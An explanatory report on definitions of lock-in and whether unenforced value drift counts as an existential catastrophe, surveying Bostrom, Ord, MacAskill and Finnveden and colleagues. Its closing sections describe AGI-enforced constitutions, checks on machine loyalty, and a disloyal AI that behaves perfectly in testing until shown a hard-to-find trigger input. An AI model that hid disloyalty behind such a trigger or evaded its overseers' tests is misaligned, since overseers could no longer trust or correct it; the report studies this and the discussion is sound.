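# Lock-in without enforcement, and when value drift counts as an existential catastrophe

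## The question and the terms it uses

Lock-in is a change after which some feature of the world is very likely to stay within a much narrower range for a very long time. Philosophers who think about humanity's long-run future worry about it mostly because that feature might be bad, and their usual example is a world dictatorship that no one can overthrow. It is obvious why the bad state lasts in that example, since somebody forces everyone else to keep it, but cases without a dictator are harder to judge.

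Suppose that over many generations people around the world come to think less and less of those who cannot work. At first families visit their old and disabled relatives a little less often and feel a little less bad about it. Later they begin to resent the cost of keeping them. A few centuries on, families on every continent kill disabled infants at birth and kill people who have turned sixty at a cheerful ceremony, which the sixty-year-olds attend gladly, as their own parents did. No government ordered this, no movement campaigned for it, and nobody punishes the rare person who objects. Each generation took on its parents' feelings and went slightly further, without anyone producing an argument that changed people's minds. This report calls this the drift case.

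The first question is whether the world in the drift case is locked in. It isn't held in place by enforcement, meaning action taken to prevent or punish departures from a state, and a population that drifted into these values could perhaps drift out again. The answer also depends on the definition of lock-in, which varies between writers. The second question is what permanence and worldwide extent add. This needs an argument, because the killing would be terrible for the people killed even if it stopped after two centuries or never spread beyond one continent. The third question is whether the loss is existential, given that humanity has survived, is content, and may be rich.

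### Bostrom's two definitions

Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" and has defined it twice. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorted dangers by scope (personal, local or global) and by intensity (endurable or terminal). People can recover from an endurable harm or at least cope with it. A terminal harm either kills its victims or severely and permanently reduces their chance of living the sort of life they aspire to, as a life sentence in prison does to one person. Existential risks are both global and terminal, where a bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential."

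Bostrom's examples of what his definition excludes are useful for thinking about value drift. He wrote that a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade would be extremely horrible but endurable for humanity as a whole, which could eventually recover. He was inclined to say the same of a stifling religious age, even a global one, provided it passed. So on this definition, even a horrible worldwide state does not count unless it is permanent.

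Bostrom divided existential disasters into four classes, and the one closest to drift is what he called a whimper. In a whimper, a posthuman civilization (roughly, one whose members have capacities far beyond ours) evolves gradually and irrevocably until the things we value have vanished or survive only in minuscule amounts. This could happen if evolutionary competition eroded core values, even if nobody intended the outcome. But the people in the drift case may never become posthuman. Their case would then be what Bostrom called a crunch, in which human life continues but never develops into posthumanity. He listed a misguided world government as one possible cause of a crunch, but allowed that other stable social equilibria might also block progress permanently.

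The later definition, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom 2013), counts a risk as existential if it threatens either to kill off intelligent life from Earth too early or to drastically and permanently ruin its "potential for desirable future development." Bostrom added the word "desirable" and extended the scale of scope to cover time as well as geography, so an existential risk must now affect all, or almost all, future generations.

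The four classes also changed and are now defined by technological maturity, by which Bostrom means a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. Humanity might go extinct before reaching maturity, or survive but never reach it, which is permanent stagnation. It might reach maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", which he calls flawed realization, or reach it with good prospects and then ruin them, which is subsequent ruination. The drift case could fall into any of the last three, whether or not anyone enforces the result. It is stagnation if the drifting world stops inventing things, flawed realization if the world still has contempt for the weak when it reaches maturity, and ruination if the drift begins only afterwards.

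Calling an outcome "dismally and irremediably flawed" involves a value judgment, because a dismal outcome is one that realizes only a small part of the value humanity could otherwise have had. Bostrom accepts that the concept of existential risk is partly evaluative, since stagnation and extinction can be described without taking a moral view but the other two classes cannot. "Irremediably" seems more factual. It means that nobody could feasibly fix the outcome later. In the drift case, though, people could stop the killing tomorrow if they wanted to, but they do not want to. The definition does not specify whether a remedy is feasible when everyone is able to apply it and no one is willing.

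### Ord's definition, and the difference between a risk and a catastrophe

In the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* (2020), a podcast interview about his book of that name, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord described an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential" and an existential risk as the risk of such a catastrophe. By potential he means the value of the best worlds that humanity could realistically bring about. He pictures all the courses history could still take as a vast cloud of paths. Extinction shrinks the cloud to a single path with no human choices left on it, and a lasting dystopia confines humanity to a very bad corner of it.

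Destruction need not be total. In a passage of the book that the research group Convergence Analysis quotes, Ord includes cases where some very minor kinds of flourishing remain possible, or where there is still a remote chance of recovery. He leaves the threshold vague on purpose and says only that the greater part of the potential must be gone, with very little remaining. (A rival approach measures the loss in expected value, the average value of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability.)

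Writers often confuse existential risk with existential catastrophe. Convergence Analysis cites a paper by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that gives certain pandemics a one in ten thousand chance of "causing an existential risk". Read literally, that is a chance of a chance of catastrophe, and it is hard to know what the number measures. In Bostrom's sense, there can be a risk of a catastrophe that is physically impossible, because risk depends on what people know when they act. Before the first atomic explosion in 1945, there was some concern that it would ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk.

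With slow changes, the more likely problem is that no one recognizes a catastrophe as one. Ord dates a catastrophe by the point of no return, not by the suffering that follows. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he writes that people now might all but lock in a climate disaster that arrives much later. He compares a civilization that locks in a mediocre state to a child whose parents decide not to educate it. An observer could name the day the parents decided, even though the child does not suffer that day. With value drift, no one makes such a decision on a particular day, and if there is a point of no return, people will pass it without noticing.

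### Three ways to lose the future, and three kinds of dystopia

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) sorts existential catastrophes into three kinds by what gets locked in. The first is extinction, which leaves a world without humans. The second is unrecoverable collapse, in which humans survive without civilization. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the blog of the *Los Angeles Review of Books*, Ord gave the example of a disaster that ruins the environment so badly that people can never rebuild and remain foragers forever. The third is unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives but is "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value."

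Ord introduces this division by saying that losing our potential means getting locked into a bad set of futures. So the drifted world can be an existential catastrophe in his sense only if it is locked in, however many people die in it. Whether it then counts depends on how much value is left in it compared with what was possible.

Ord further divides dystopias by how many of the people living in one want it, according to the entry on dystopia at the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement.

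In an enforced dystopia, some people impose the state of affairs they want on everyone else. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is the best-known fictional example, and the entry suggests North Korea as a local one. Most readers think of this kind first. The Alignment Forum's short reference entry *Existential risk* gives only two examples of what the term covers: human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism.

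An undesired dystopia persists even though nobody wants it, because what is best for each person is bad for everyone together. For example, if each person does better by using resources freely whatever the others do, they jointly exhaust the resources. The EA Forum entry adds an example from the writer Scott Alexander, a society in which all citizens give themselves strong electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who stops.

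In a desired dystopia, most people want the world they have. Ord's examples, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, are worlds that never recognize some key form of harm or injustice, worlds that lock in a single fundamentalist religion, and worlds in which people deliberately replace themselves with something they don't realize is much less valuable, such as machines that cannot feel. The value drift case belongs in this category and is closest to Ord's first example.

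Of the three, only the enforced dystopia has enforcement in its definition, though the others may also involve force. Alexander's citizens kill one another for disobedience although none of them likes the rule, and a world with a single religion might well have religious police. If belief were widespread enough, that world would still be a desired dystopia without the police. So someone who holds that lock-in requires enforcement disagrees with Ord, because they must say that a bad world that everyone freely endorses could last for a long time but could never be an unrecoverable dystopia.

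The word "dystopia" can also mislead because it suggests misery. The EA Forum entry defines it as a civilization devoid of most value, and notes that what qualifies therefore depends on one's moral theory. A world in which everybody lived as well as the most privileged citizens of today's richest countries, but never any better, might count as a dystopia for a classical utilitarian, because much more happiness was possible. The drift case is easier to classify, because it includes practices that nearly every current moral view condemns.

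### What value drift is

Value drift is change in what people or institutions value that no one chose and that better reasons do not explain.

Drift differs from deliberate indoctrination in that no one chose the change. Bostrom imagined a fundamentalist religious or ecological movement that comes to dominate the world and secures its government against revolt with advanced surveillance or mind control. The values of that world might end up as alien as those of the drift case, but particular people chose and instilled them, so an opponent could argue with those people or try to stop them, which is not possible with drift. The distinction is not always clean, because drift can follow indoctrination, as when a founder designs a creed that his followers change over centuries into something he never taught.

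The condition about reasons separates drift from moral progress, which can be just as slow. Ord (2020) remarks in *The Long Reflection*, an excerpt from his book, that it can be hard to tell from year to year whether things are getting better or worse, but that over centuries persecution and intolerance have clearly declined and personal freedom and political equality have grown. A devout European of 1600 would have been appalled by some of what the world came to endorse, such as the free practice of heresy. If the change was still progress, that is because there were good reasons for toleration and those reasons helped bring it about. By the same test, a society that became tolerant merely through fashion would have drifted to a good result by luck, so drift is not bad by definition.

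Bostrom relies on a similar distinction when he describes the condition humanity should try to reach. He wants humanity to reach it with its values uncorrupted and, if possible, improved, so he cannot regard every change in present values as a loss. Corruption is hard to tell from improvement, because people in the drift case would describe their own history as progress and could give reasons for saying so.

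Biologists use "drift" for random change, as opposed to natural selection. Value drift is broader and includes change driven by selection, such as the evolutionary erosion of values in Bostrom's whimper. Such change counts as value drift because nobody chooses what selection favours, and a value's ability to spread is no reason to hold it.

### Why the label matters

The definition of "existential risk" matters because people who work on the long-term future use the label to decide what to work on. Some writers would prefer a narrower definition, and *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that the term more often refers to extinction alone. Bostrom gives the most explicit rule for using the label to choose what to work on.

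Bostrom's maxipok rule is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. The argument for it rests on the number of possible future lives. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there is room for 10<sup>16</sup> lives. Lowering the chance of losing them by a millionth of one percentage point, or one part in a hundred million, is then worth 100 million lives in expectation. Bostrom treats this as a low estimate because it leaves out space settlement and digital minds. He presents maxipok as a rule of thumb for people who want to benefit humanity as a whole, not as a principle without exceptions.

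Maxipok sorts outcomes into only two categories, OK outcomes and existential catastrophes. If the drift case counts as OK, someone who follows maxipok has no reason to put resources into preventing it, except where drift makes some other catastrophe more likely. If it counts as an existential catastrophe, reducing the probability of drift by one percentage point counts exactly as much as reducing the probability of extinction by the same amount. Convergence Analysis would put a change that destroys some but not the vast majority of humanity's potential in an intermediate category, "non-existential trajectory changes", and it warns that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

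Ord has a separate reason for giving existential risks priority. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he argues that an existential catastrophe is a loss future people could never recover, so the work to prevent it has to come first. This is his response to the suggestion that future people should be left to deal with their own problems because they will probably be richer and more capable than people now. His argument clearly applies to extinction. In the drift case, later generations still exist and have every means of changing course, and whether they can reverse the loss depends on what it takes for a state to be locked in.

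## What makes a state locked in

Three cases besides the drift case help show how the rival definitions of lock-in differ. They come from the philosopher William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), an essay on whether people alive now can affect the very distant future.

In one of his cases, a few rulers shape the whole world as they like. They are free to change their minds and reform it, but they never will. In another, a society swings between boom and bust forever. In the last, either the United States or China comes to dominate all other powers. The winner's system of government then changes beyond recognition, but which of the two won still matters for the long run.

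### A state with no exit

The word "lock-in" suggests a state that nobody can leave. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in* entry defines the term as a state in which the values that determine the long-term future of life from Earth "can no longer be altered." Ord's slightly weaker wording in *The Precipice* is that key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change."

This fits extinction well, but with the rulers it is unclear who has to lack an exit. Their subjects have none, while the rulers have one that they never take. If the rulers' freedom counts, their world is not locked in, even if it is certain that nothing will change. MacAskill objects to the no-exit definition for this reason. He thinks the central scenarios that the term should cover include those where powerful people could change society but won't.

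Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) reject Ord's wording on similar grounds in *AGI and Lock-in*. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, would make it feasible to keep a society's values fixed for millions of years. Some members of such a society might be machines built to dislike certain changes. Suppose such machines run a government and have a settled aversion to amending its constitution. The constitution is open to change in the sense that they have the power to amend it, but anyone who understood the machines would expect it to stay as it is. Lukas Finnveden, the paper's lead author, said in an interview with the newsletter Future Matters that he would not draw a strong distinction in this context between disliking a change and being unable to make it.

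The people in the drift case are in much the same position as these machines, except that nobody built them that way. On a strict reading of the no-exit definition, their world is not locked in, because they could cancel the next ceremony. A defender of the definition might reply that people who have never doubted the ceremony cannot really choose to cancel it, but here "cannot" means only that they almost certainly will not, which is a claim about probability rather than about whether an exit exists.

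### A state that will very probably last

In the Future Matters interview, Finnveden equates lock-in with "predictable stability", meaning that a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The probability is the one that a highly informed and reasonable observer would give, so that lock-in does not happen merely because someone believes it has. Finnveden and colleagues picture an observer who has watched millions of civilizations like ours but cannot predict the weather, the exact DNA of future people, or similar details.

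On this definition, whether a state is locked in depends on how likely anyone is to use an exit, not on whether one exists. If a society's chance of leaving its present state in any given century (its escape chance) is a constant *p*, the state survives *n* centuries with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With an escape chance of 1%, the state has only a 37% chance of surviving ten thousand years. To have a 90% chance of surviving a million years, it needs an escape chance of about one in 95,000 per century. A state with no exit is the limiting case, where *p* is zero. In a note to the essay in Forethought's *Better Futures*, MacAskill mentions the mathematical name for this, an "absorbing state", which a randomly changing system never leaves once it has entered.

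The rulers' world is locked in under this definition because it is assumed that the rulers will never reform it. The drift case is locked in if its chance of escape is low enough, but the story does not specify that chance.

MacAskill objects that the persistence definition depends on how much a society may change while still counting as being in the same state. If it may change a lot, too many things count as locked in. His example is a common-sense utopia that lasts for thousands of years. Described coarsely enough, it is a single persisting state even if its people keep revising their ideas and institutions, yet few would call it locked in. If a society may change only a little, the definition excludes the boom-and-bust society because its wealth never settles, although it is stuck in an obvious sense. The hegemon is a further problem because its government at the moment of victory doesn't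 last. No state persists, but the victory may still have settled a great deal.

One way to make "the same state" precise is to call a feature locked in over a long interval if every measurement of it stays within chosen error bounds. The Great Pyramid passes this test although it has lost many stones. Values are harder to measure, but in the drift case one could use the share of people who die at the ceremony. Someone still has to choose the bounds, so MacAskill's difficulty becomes the question of how wide to set them. A society that grew rich once and stayed rich would also stay within bounds wide enough for both boom and bust.

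Constancy within error bounds also differs from predictable stability, because it depends on what happened, not on what was likely to happen. A regime that survived a thousand years of failed coups by luck meets this criterion, and so does one that was never in danger. Applying the criterion to the future requires estimating a probability, and most people who worry about lock-in want to know about it in advance.

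### A fall in uncertainty

The formal definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, by Finnveden and colleagues, deals better with the hegemon than the one Finnveden gave in the interview. A feature is locked in at a particular time if there is notable uncertainty before that time about how it will turn out in the long run, and significantly less uncertainty afterward, with far fewer possibilities having more than a trivial probability. MacAskill calls this the best definition he knows.

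Suppose that before the United States and China compete for dominance, a well-informed observer thinks the world could end up with any of four forms of government and gives each a 25% chance. After one country wins, the observer gives two of the four a 49% chance each and the other two 1% each. The eventual form of government has become locked in to a pair of possibilities, even if neither exists yet and the winner's present constitution will soon be gone. The boom-and-bust society is also locked in, because it has become clear that it will keep alternating and never grow steadily or collapse for good, even though nobody can say whether a given year ten thousand years from now will be a boom or a bust.

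The main concern is a special case called global value lock-in. Before it happens, powerful actors might adopt many different values. Afterwards, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will ever adopt values from outside it. Permanent global value lock-in lasts until the civilization ends. The term also covers lock-in that ends earlier, if it lasts at least millions of years and substantially affects how valuable the long-run future is. One example is a set of values that prevails for a billion years until the civilization meets aliens.

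In the drift case, everyone on Earth shares the new contempt for people who cannot work, so all powerful actors share it too. It is unclear whether any of them is likely to give it up. If that became very unlikely, nobody could say exactly when it had. The definition allows for this, since Finnveden and colleagues accept that lock-in can have no sharp starting point. They describe a society that grows more confident of its values over hundreds of years and becomes less and less likely to depart from them. Drift could have the same effect without the society reflecting on its values.

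The two definitions give different results for drift that was bound to happen. Suppose large, rich societies always come to despise the weak, so that a well-informed observer could have predicted the ceremonies from the start. The outcome was then never notably uncertain, so under the uncertainty definition no lock-in ever occurs, although the killing may go on forever. Under the persistence definition, the practice is still locked in.

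Finnveden admits a different weakness in his definition of lock-in. It covers both one person's rash decision to fix society according to their current opinions and the settled view of a thoughtful society that has considered every argument it can find and would still listen to a new one. In the Future Matters interview, he says that a very democratic and open-minded world could count as locked in for this reason, and he concludes that the term does not separate good futures from bad ones. Some locked-in features might be welcome, such as institutions that stop a small group from seizing power. The no-exit definition at least distinguishes people who have stopped changing their minds from people who can no longer act on a change of mind.

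### A single decision-maker with stable values

Jess Riedel, whose unfinished work grew into *AGI and Lock-in*, had earlier used a narrower definition. In *Value lock-in notes* (Riedel 2021), values are locked in when there is an AGI singleton whose values do not change over time. "Singleton" is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The lock-in is global if it extends to all life originating from Earth.

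The restriction to AGI excludes all human rulers. Even without it, the rulers would qualify only if they acted as one agency, so a balance of power between two equally stubborn dictators would not qualify. The hegemon may be a singleton, but its values are unlikely to have stayed stable while its government changed radically. The drift case could never qualify, however long it lasted, because no one is in charge.

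The table applies each definition to the four cases, with Riedel's definition widened to allow human decision-makers.

| Definition | Rulers who never reform | Endless boom and bust | Transformed hegemon | Drift case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No exit | No, because the rulers can reform | Yes, if nobody can end the cycle | No | No, because people can stop |
| Very likely to last | Yes | Only if the cycle itself is the feature | No | Yes, if the escape chance is low enough |
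| Constant within error bounds | Yes, in hindsight | Only with wide bounds | No | Yes, in hindsight, if the killing lasts |
| Fall in uncertainty | Yes, if other outcomes were once likely | Yes, if other patterns were once likely | Yes, if the victory excludes most outcomes | Yes, if other values were once likely and no longer are |
| One decision-maker with stable values | Yes, if they act as one | No | No | No |

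The opening definition of lock-in, a lasting narrowing of some feature's range, combines the persistence and uncertainty definitions. Boom and bust counts as lock-in under this definition because the range can include both phases. The hegemon counts if the feature is the set of governments the world might end up with. Whether drift counts still depends on the chance of escape.

### Lock-in and path dependence

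MacAskill's central concept is instead persistent path-dependence. Path dependence means that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could easily have gone otherwise. An effect counts as persistent path-dependence if (1) history could easily have gone differently and not produced it, (2) it can be expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, assuming that civilization lasts a long time, and (3) it predictably changes the expected value of the future. MacAskill needs all three conditions to answer critics who think that the effects of present actions fade with time.

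He changed terms for two reasons. First, the uncertainty definition has no sharp boundary, since nobody has said how much uncertainty is "notable" or how large a reduction is "significant". Lock-in is then "basically just a large amount of predictable path-dependence", and the concept that matters is predictable path-dependence, which comes in degrees. Second, he writes in a note in Forethought's *Better Futures* that the word "lock-in" caused a lot of confusion in drafts of the essay and can make readers underestimate how much good they could do by changing the course of history. He now uses it only as a simplification.

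For example, suppose that two of the four forms of government would be worth 100 and the other two nothing. If each has a 25% chance before the contest, the expected value is 50. If one country's victory raises the chance of each good form to 30% and lowers the chance of each bad one to 20%, the expected value rises to 60. Nothing is locked in, since all four outcomes remain quite likely, but anyone who cares about the long run should care who wins.

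Lock-in can also happen without any change in expected value. If the victory leaves one good form and one bad form at 49% each and the other two at 1% each, the uncertainty has fallen sharply but the expected value is still 50. So lock-in on the uncertainty definition does not guarantee MacAskill's third condition, even though he describes it as a large amount of path dependence. His concept is about effects on the value of the future, while the uncertainty definition is only about predictability.

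The drift case can count as persistent path-dependence without a dictator or a point of no return. It does so if the contempt arose by accident, is expected to last for a good part of human history, and lowers the expected value of the future. If the drift was inevitable, it fails the first condition, for the same reason that there was no lock-in event under the uncertainty definition.

### Whether enforcement is part of the meaning

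Only Riedel's definition specifies how a state stays in place, which is through a decision-maker with stable values who might never need to use force. The no-exit definition implies some obstacle but doesn't identify it. The other definitions describe only the outcome. The definition of global value lock-in mentions powerful actors, which establishes whose values count but not why they last.

Some lock-in involves no enforcement. Finnveden and colleagues give human extinction as an example of a lock-in event, and extinction lasts without anyone enforcing it. Their other example is a future in which many independent groups set out to settle space in different directions, after which global coordination is permanently infeasible. The distances between the groups could be enough to prevent coordination without anyone forbidding it.

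Even the standard example of enforced lock-in depends on some values lasting without enforcement. Enforcement explains why the rulers' subjects obey, but not why the rulers go on wanting the same things. If the rulers police one another, their continued support for the policing also needs explaining. At some point the explanation has to be that certain people's values stay the same without anyone forcing them to. This is a problem for the view that values differ from the examples above because living people can always reconsider unless somebody stops them. Whether a whole population's values could last in the same way is a further question, because populations replace their members and a few long-lived rulers may not, and it cannot be settled by definition.

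MacAskill describes how advanced enough technology could let people choose the preferences of the next generation. A dictator could then create citizens who sincerely approve of the regime, and he would not need to watch them because he would know they would never rebel. This is arguably still enforcement, carried out once and in advance, since the dictator designs his citizens to prevent rebellion. But MacAskill points out that the same technology could fix values without a dictator. Parents everywhere might give their children the moral views of the day simply because they thought those views were right. Even without trying to hold society in place, they would remove one of the main ways moral views have changed, which is children growing up to disagree with their parents.

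Finnveden and colleagues also suggest, without arguing for it at length, that the world's values might stabilize by default. This could happen if no major technologies were left to invent, people no longer died, anyone could cheaply build AI systems that reliably pursued any goal, and no goal gave its holders a competitive advantage. Each of these conditions would remove a source of change, so values might settle even if no one made much effort to preserve them.

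Enforcement is therefore one possible cause of lock-in, not part of its meaning. If we reserved the word for enforced states, we would need another word for unenforced states that are just as bad and just as likely to last, and we would have no less reason to worry about them. Enforcement is still evidence of lock-in, since the presence of a secret police force is one reason to think that the chance of escape is low. In the drift case, an observer would need a different reason, because the story explains how people came to approve of the killing but not why their descendants would continue to approve of it.

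## Bad states held in place by enforcement

An action is enforcement if its purpose is to prevent or punish departures from a state of affairs. A border fence built to keep people in a country is enforcement, but a mountain range that keeps them in is not, because nobody put it there for that purpose. Enforcement doesn't have to be violent. If neighbours stop speaking to a family that skipped a ceremony in order to make the family conform, they are enforcing the ceremony.

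In central enforcement, the enforcer is a ruler, a government or a machine that others cannot overrule. In shared enforcement, the ordinary members of a society keep the bad state in place by punishing one another, with no one in charge. One test is whether anyone could end the punishment by ordering it to stop. A dictator could disband the secret police, but no one has the authority to make a village stop disapproving. Many societies have both kinds of enforcement. Secret police, for example, rely on neighbours who inform on one another.

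### Why totalitarian regimes have not lasted

The harshest central enforcers of the twentieth century did not last long. In "The totalitarian threat", a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asks whether that was inevitable or lucky. He defines totalitarian regimes as governments that try to remake human behaviour and rule by terror because people do not want to change. These regimes killed more than 100 million civilians. Caplan thinks they are probably not a global catastrophic risk if they always collapse quickly, but that future regimes could learn from the mistakes of earlier ones if those collapsed by accident.

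Caplan concludes that the regimes of Hitler, Stalin and Mao could have lasted much longer. Hitler faced no serious opposition at home once he was dictator, and only military defeat removed him. Stalin and Mao both ruled until they died. Their regimes softened because of their successors. Khrushchev killed far fewer people than Stalin and released most of the slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Later Gorbachev began a moderate liberalization that got out of control. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions to death, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began, so Caplan rejects the popular explanation that communism had proved unworkable. The new leaders could have carried on but were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

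The evidence for this is thin, as Caplan admits, because there were few such regimes, and the collapses across the Soviet bloc were linked and so count as a single observation. But it is evidence against the idea that a government that makes its people miserable must soon fall.

On Caplan's account, the weak point is succession. He thinks new leaders lost faith mainly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier, which senior officials saw at first hand. A regime can cut off contact with them, as North Korea and communist Albania did, but then it cannot borrow ideas from abroad and falls behind its rivals, until one of them can overthrow it at little risk. A regime would face neither problem if there were no freer countries left.

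Caplan later gave another reason why successors are milder. In *The Theory and Practice of Oligarchical Collectivism Book Club Commentary Part 6*, an Econlib post on Orwell, he suggests that revolutions select for bloodthirsty, risk-taking believers, while established regimes attract cautious opportunists, who vastly outnumber the believers after two generations. This makes his solution to the dilemma less secure, because if careers in a stable government attract people with little appetite for terror, a regime could soften even in a world with nothing better to compare it with.

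### Closing the exits

Besides succession, Finnveden and colleagues discuss three other sources of past instability: foreign intervention, new technology and the social change it brings, and internal rebellion. They do not claim that the list is complete. They argue that old regimes fell for reasons that may not apply in future, so the long record of fallen regimes is weak evidence that no regime could ever last.

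A regime would have to deal with all four. If each has a 1% chance per year of bringing it down, the regime lasts about 25 years on average. Eliminating three of them raises the average to only 100 years, because the fourth remains. This may be why curing old age would not help most dictators much. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged, presumably because most lose power in some other way first. Stalin and Mao were unusual in having little to fear besides old age, so Sandberg's average is compatible with Caplan's claim about them.

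Foreign intervention can destroy a society by conquest or change it without fighting. The Spanish and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire about a century after it was founded. Japan had almost completely given up guns while it was isolated, and its government took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. A regime would be safe from both kinds of pressure only if it had no serious rivals, or if defence became so much easier than attack that rivals could not interfere.

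The obvious remedy for a leader's ageing and death is a leader who does not die. Caplan thinks it reasonable to believe that Stalin and Mao would still be in power today if medicine had kept them in peak condition. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill imagines that Stalin had been able to upload his mind to a computer in the 1950s, or train an AI that closely imitated him. Stalin could then have filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself.

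If leaders still have to be replaced, the regime might screen the candidates. Caplan suggests brain scans that expose secret sceptics in the ruling party, or genetic tests that keep out people disposed to think critically. He thinks better surveillance of the public would help the regime much less, because totalitarian governments already had the public under control. After Stalin, jailing a few thousand dissidents a year was enough to keep the Soviet Union in fear. The sceptics who endangered the regime were those rising through the party, and cameras in every home would not reveal what they thought.

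New technology can undermine a regime that has neither foreign enemies nor mortal leaders. Farming brought people together in larger groups and probably made them more accepting of hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. Finnveden and colleagues expect this source of change to end once people have invented every major technology. A regime might also avoid being undermined if it were so far ahead that no invention could let a weak faction overtake it, or if it banned research. New technology could still force a choice on a regime that is committed to staying in power, doing what its people want, and leaving their beliefs alone. If a new means of communication led the people to want a different government, the regime would have to give up one of these commitments.

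In some rebellions, the army or security forces turn against the government or stand aside while others do. In others, rebels win even though the government's supporters fight for it. Machines that share the regime's goals could replace the soldiers and officials who might turn. If the machines also greatly outnumbered everyone else and watched for weapons and rival armies, they could defeat the remaining rebels.

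All of this concerns what a regime could do, not what is likely. Caplan estimates a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years and then last at least a thousand more. If genetic screening for personality became cheap and accurate, his estimate would rise to 10% under extensive government regulation but fall to 3% if parents were free to choose. He calls these figures guesswork. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview on the EA Forum, ranks the problem somewhat below the most urgent ones because a regime would have to take several unlikely steps, first dominating a large part of the world and then entrenching itself. A thousand years is far shorter than the millions of years that many writers on lock-in have in mind.

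### A constitution that machines enforce

Finnveden and colleagues give the most detailed account of how enforcement could last for millions of years, assuming that AGI is available. In the Forethought essay, MacAskill retells their argument as a plan for a dominant power (a country, company, alliance or world government) that wants to preserve a constitution forever. The power would proceed as follows.

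1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution, which can be very complex, and to have enforcing it as a goal.
2. It gives this AGI the means to enforce the constitution. The AGI could run the country itself. Alternatively, engineers could build all military and police machines to obey the constitution, to stop anyone from building machines that do not, and to refer unclear cases to the AGI.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in many places, so that no local accident or attack can destroy them all.
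4. As the working machines learn and change, it loads the original AGI again from storage and uses it to check that they still follow the constitution.

MacAskill compares the last step to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the United States Constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court what they meant. Later readers of a written text must work out how it applies to situations its writers never imagined, but a stored mind could answer those questions.

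Storing the AGI accurately is the easiest part. Computers keep information as separate digits, so they can compare copies and correct mistakes by majority. If each copy of a digit independently has a 1% chance of being wrong, a majority of three copies is wrong about three times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Each additional pair of copies makes errors much rarer, and more efficient error-correcting codes do better. An earthquake or a meteor would damage nearby copies together, so the copies have to be far apart.

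The plan could start without a single world power. One country could carry it out within its own borders, and the result would last if that country later dominated the world or could permanently keep its share of power. Two countries could also build machines to enforce a treaty between them, if each could inspect the other's machines and confirm that they would obey the treaty.

### Who keeps the enforcers loyal

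A dictator needs soldiers to control the population, and perhaps secret police to control the soldiers. Someone then has to control the secret police, and adding more layers of guards doesn't solve this problem because there is no one above the last layer.

Finnveden and colleagues end the series of enforcers with ones that need no guarding because they already have the right goal. Soldiers want to survive, to be respected and to look after their families, so a government has to give them reasons to be loyal. Engineers could design an AGI whose overriding goal is to uphold the constitution. It would make mistakes, but it would not try to undermine the institution it served. They also point out that many human governments have been quite stable even though they depended on people who did not share their goals.

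That still leaves the danger that the machines will change. An AGI has to learn about the world in order to act in it, and its goals may be mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as human values seem to be. New knowledge could then alter its goals even if the computer never made an error. The proposed safeguards therefore limit how far any machine can go without a check by another that has changed less:

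- The institution often resets working machines to a version that it has tested thoroughly.
- Where a job takes long experience, such as scientific research, copies of the researcher that have spent much less time on the subject must approve each new design.
- For important decisions, the institution loads many copies of the original AGI, tells them the facts in different orders, and compares their judgments.
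- Testers run machines through simulated crises, and examine their internal workings for signs of doubt or deceit.

Testing can miss a disloyal machine because some inputs are hard to produce but easy to recognize. For example, nobody can find the two prime factors of certain enormous numbers, but anyone who has the factors can confirm them by multiplying. A disloyal machine could behave perfectly until someone showed it those factors, which the testers would be unable to find. The paper's answer is to supervise a machine closely whenever it meets such an unusual input, and to inspect its internal workings for bad intentions beforehand.

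If a question kept causing trouble, the institution could avoid it by choosing a safe but inferior option and keeping its machines away from the argument that divided them. A very cautious institution could stop all philosophy, and even all technological progress, so that it never met a situation its founders had not considered. This would make the constitution safer but also prevent anyone from discovering that it was bad.

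These safeguards can only preserve the loyalty that the first AGI had. Majority voting removes errors that occur independently in different copies, but if the original AGI subtly misunderstood the constitution, every copy would share the misunderstanding and approve it in the others. The plan therefore depends on giving AGI the intended goals in the first place, which researchers call the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues describe this problem as unsolved, but argue that solving an easier version would be enough. The machines would only need to be about as capable as people, with goals close to what the founders intended. They could also be slow and expensive, because a dominant power could ban cheaper rivals.

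The argument therefore assumes dominance for two reasons. Dominance protects the institution from its enemies and gives it time to check its machines. A government in a close race with a rival might have to use machines before it had finished testing them.

The paper expresses fairly high confidence that information can survive and that a dominant institution could defeat its opponents. It expresses less confidence that the machines' goals would stay the same, since no one has a list of every possible cause of drift. Even so, it concludes that, more likely than not, an institution could practically eliminate internal drift if it wanted to. Its confidence is highest for a society that stays on Earth for millions of years and gives up growth and invention.

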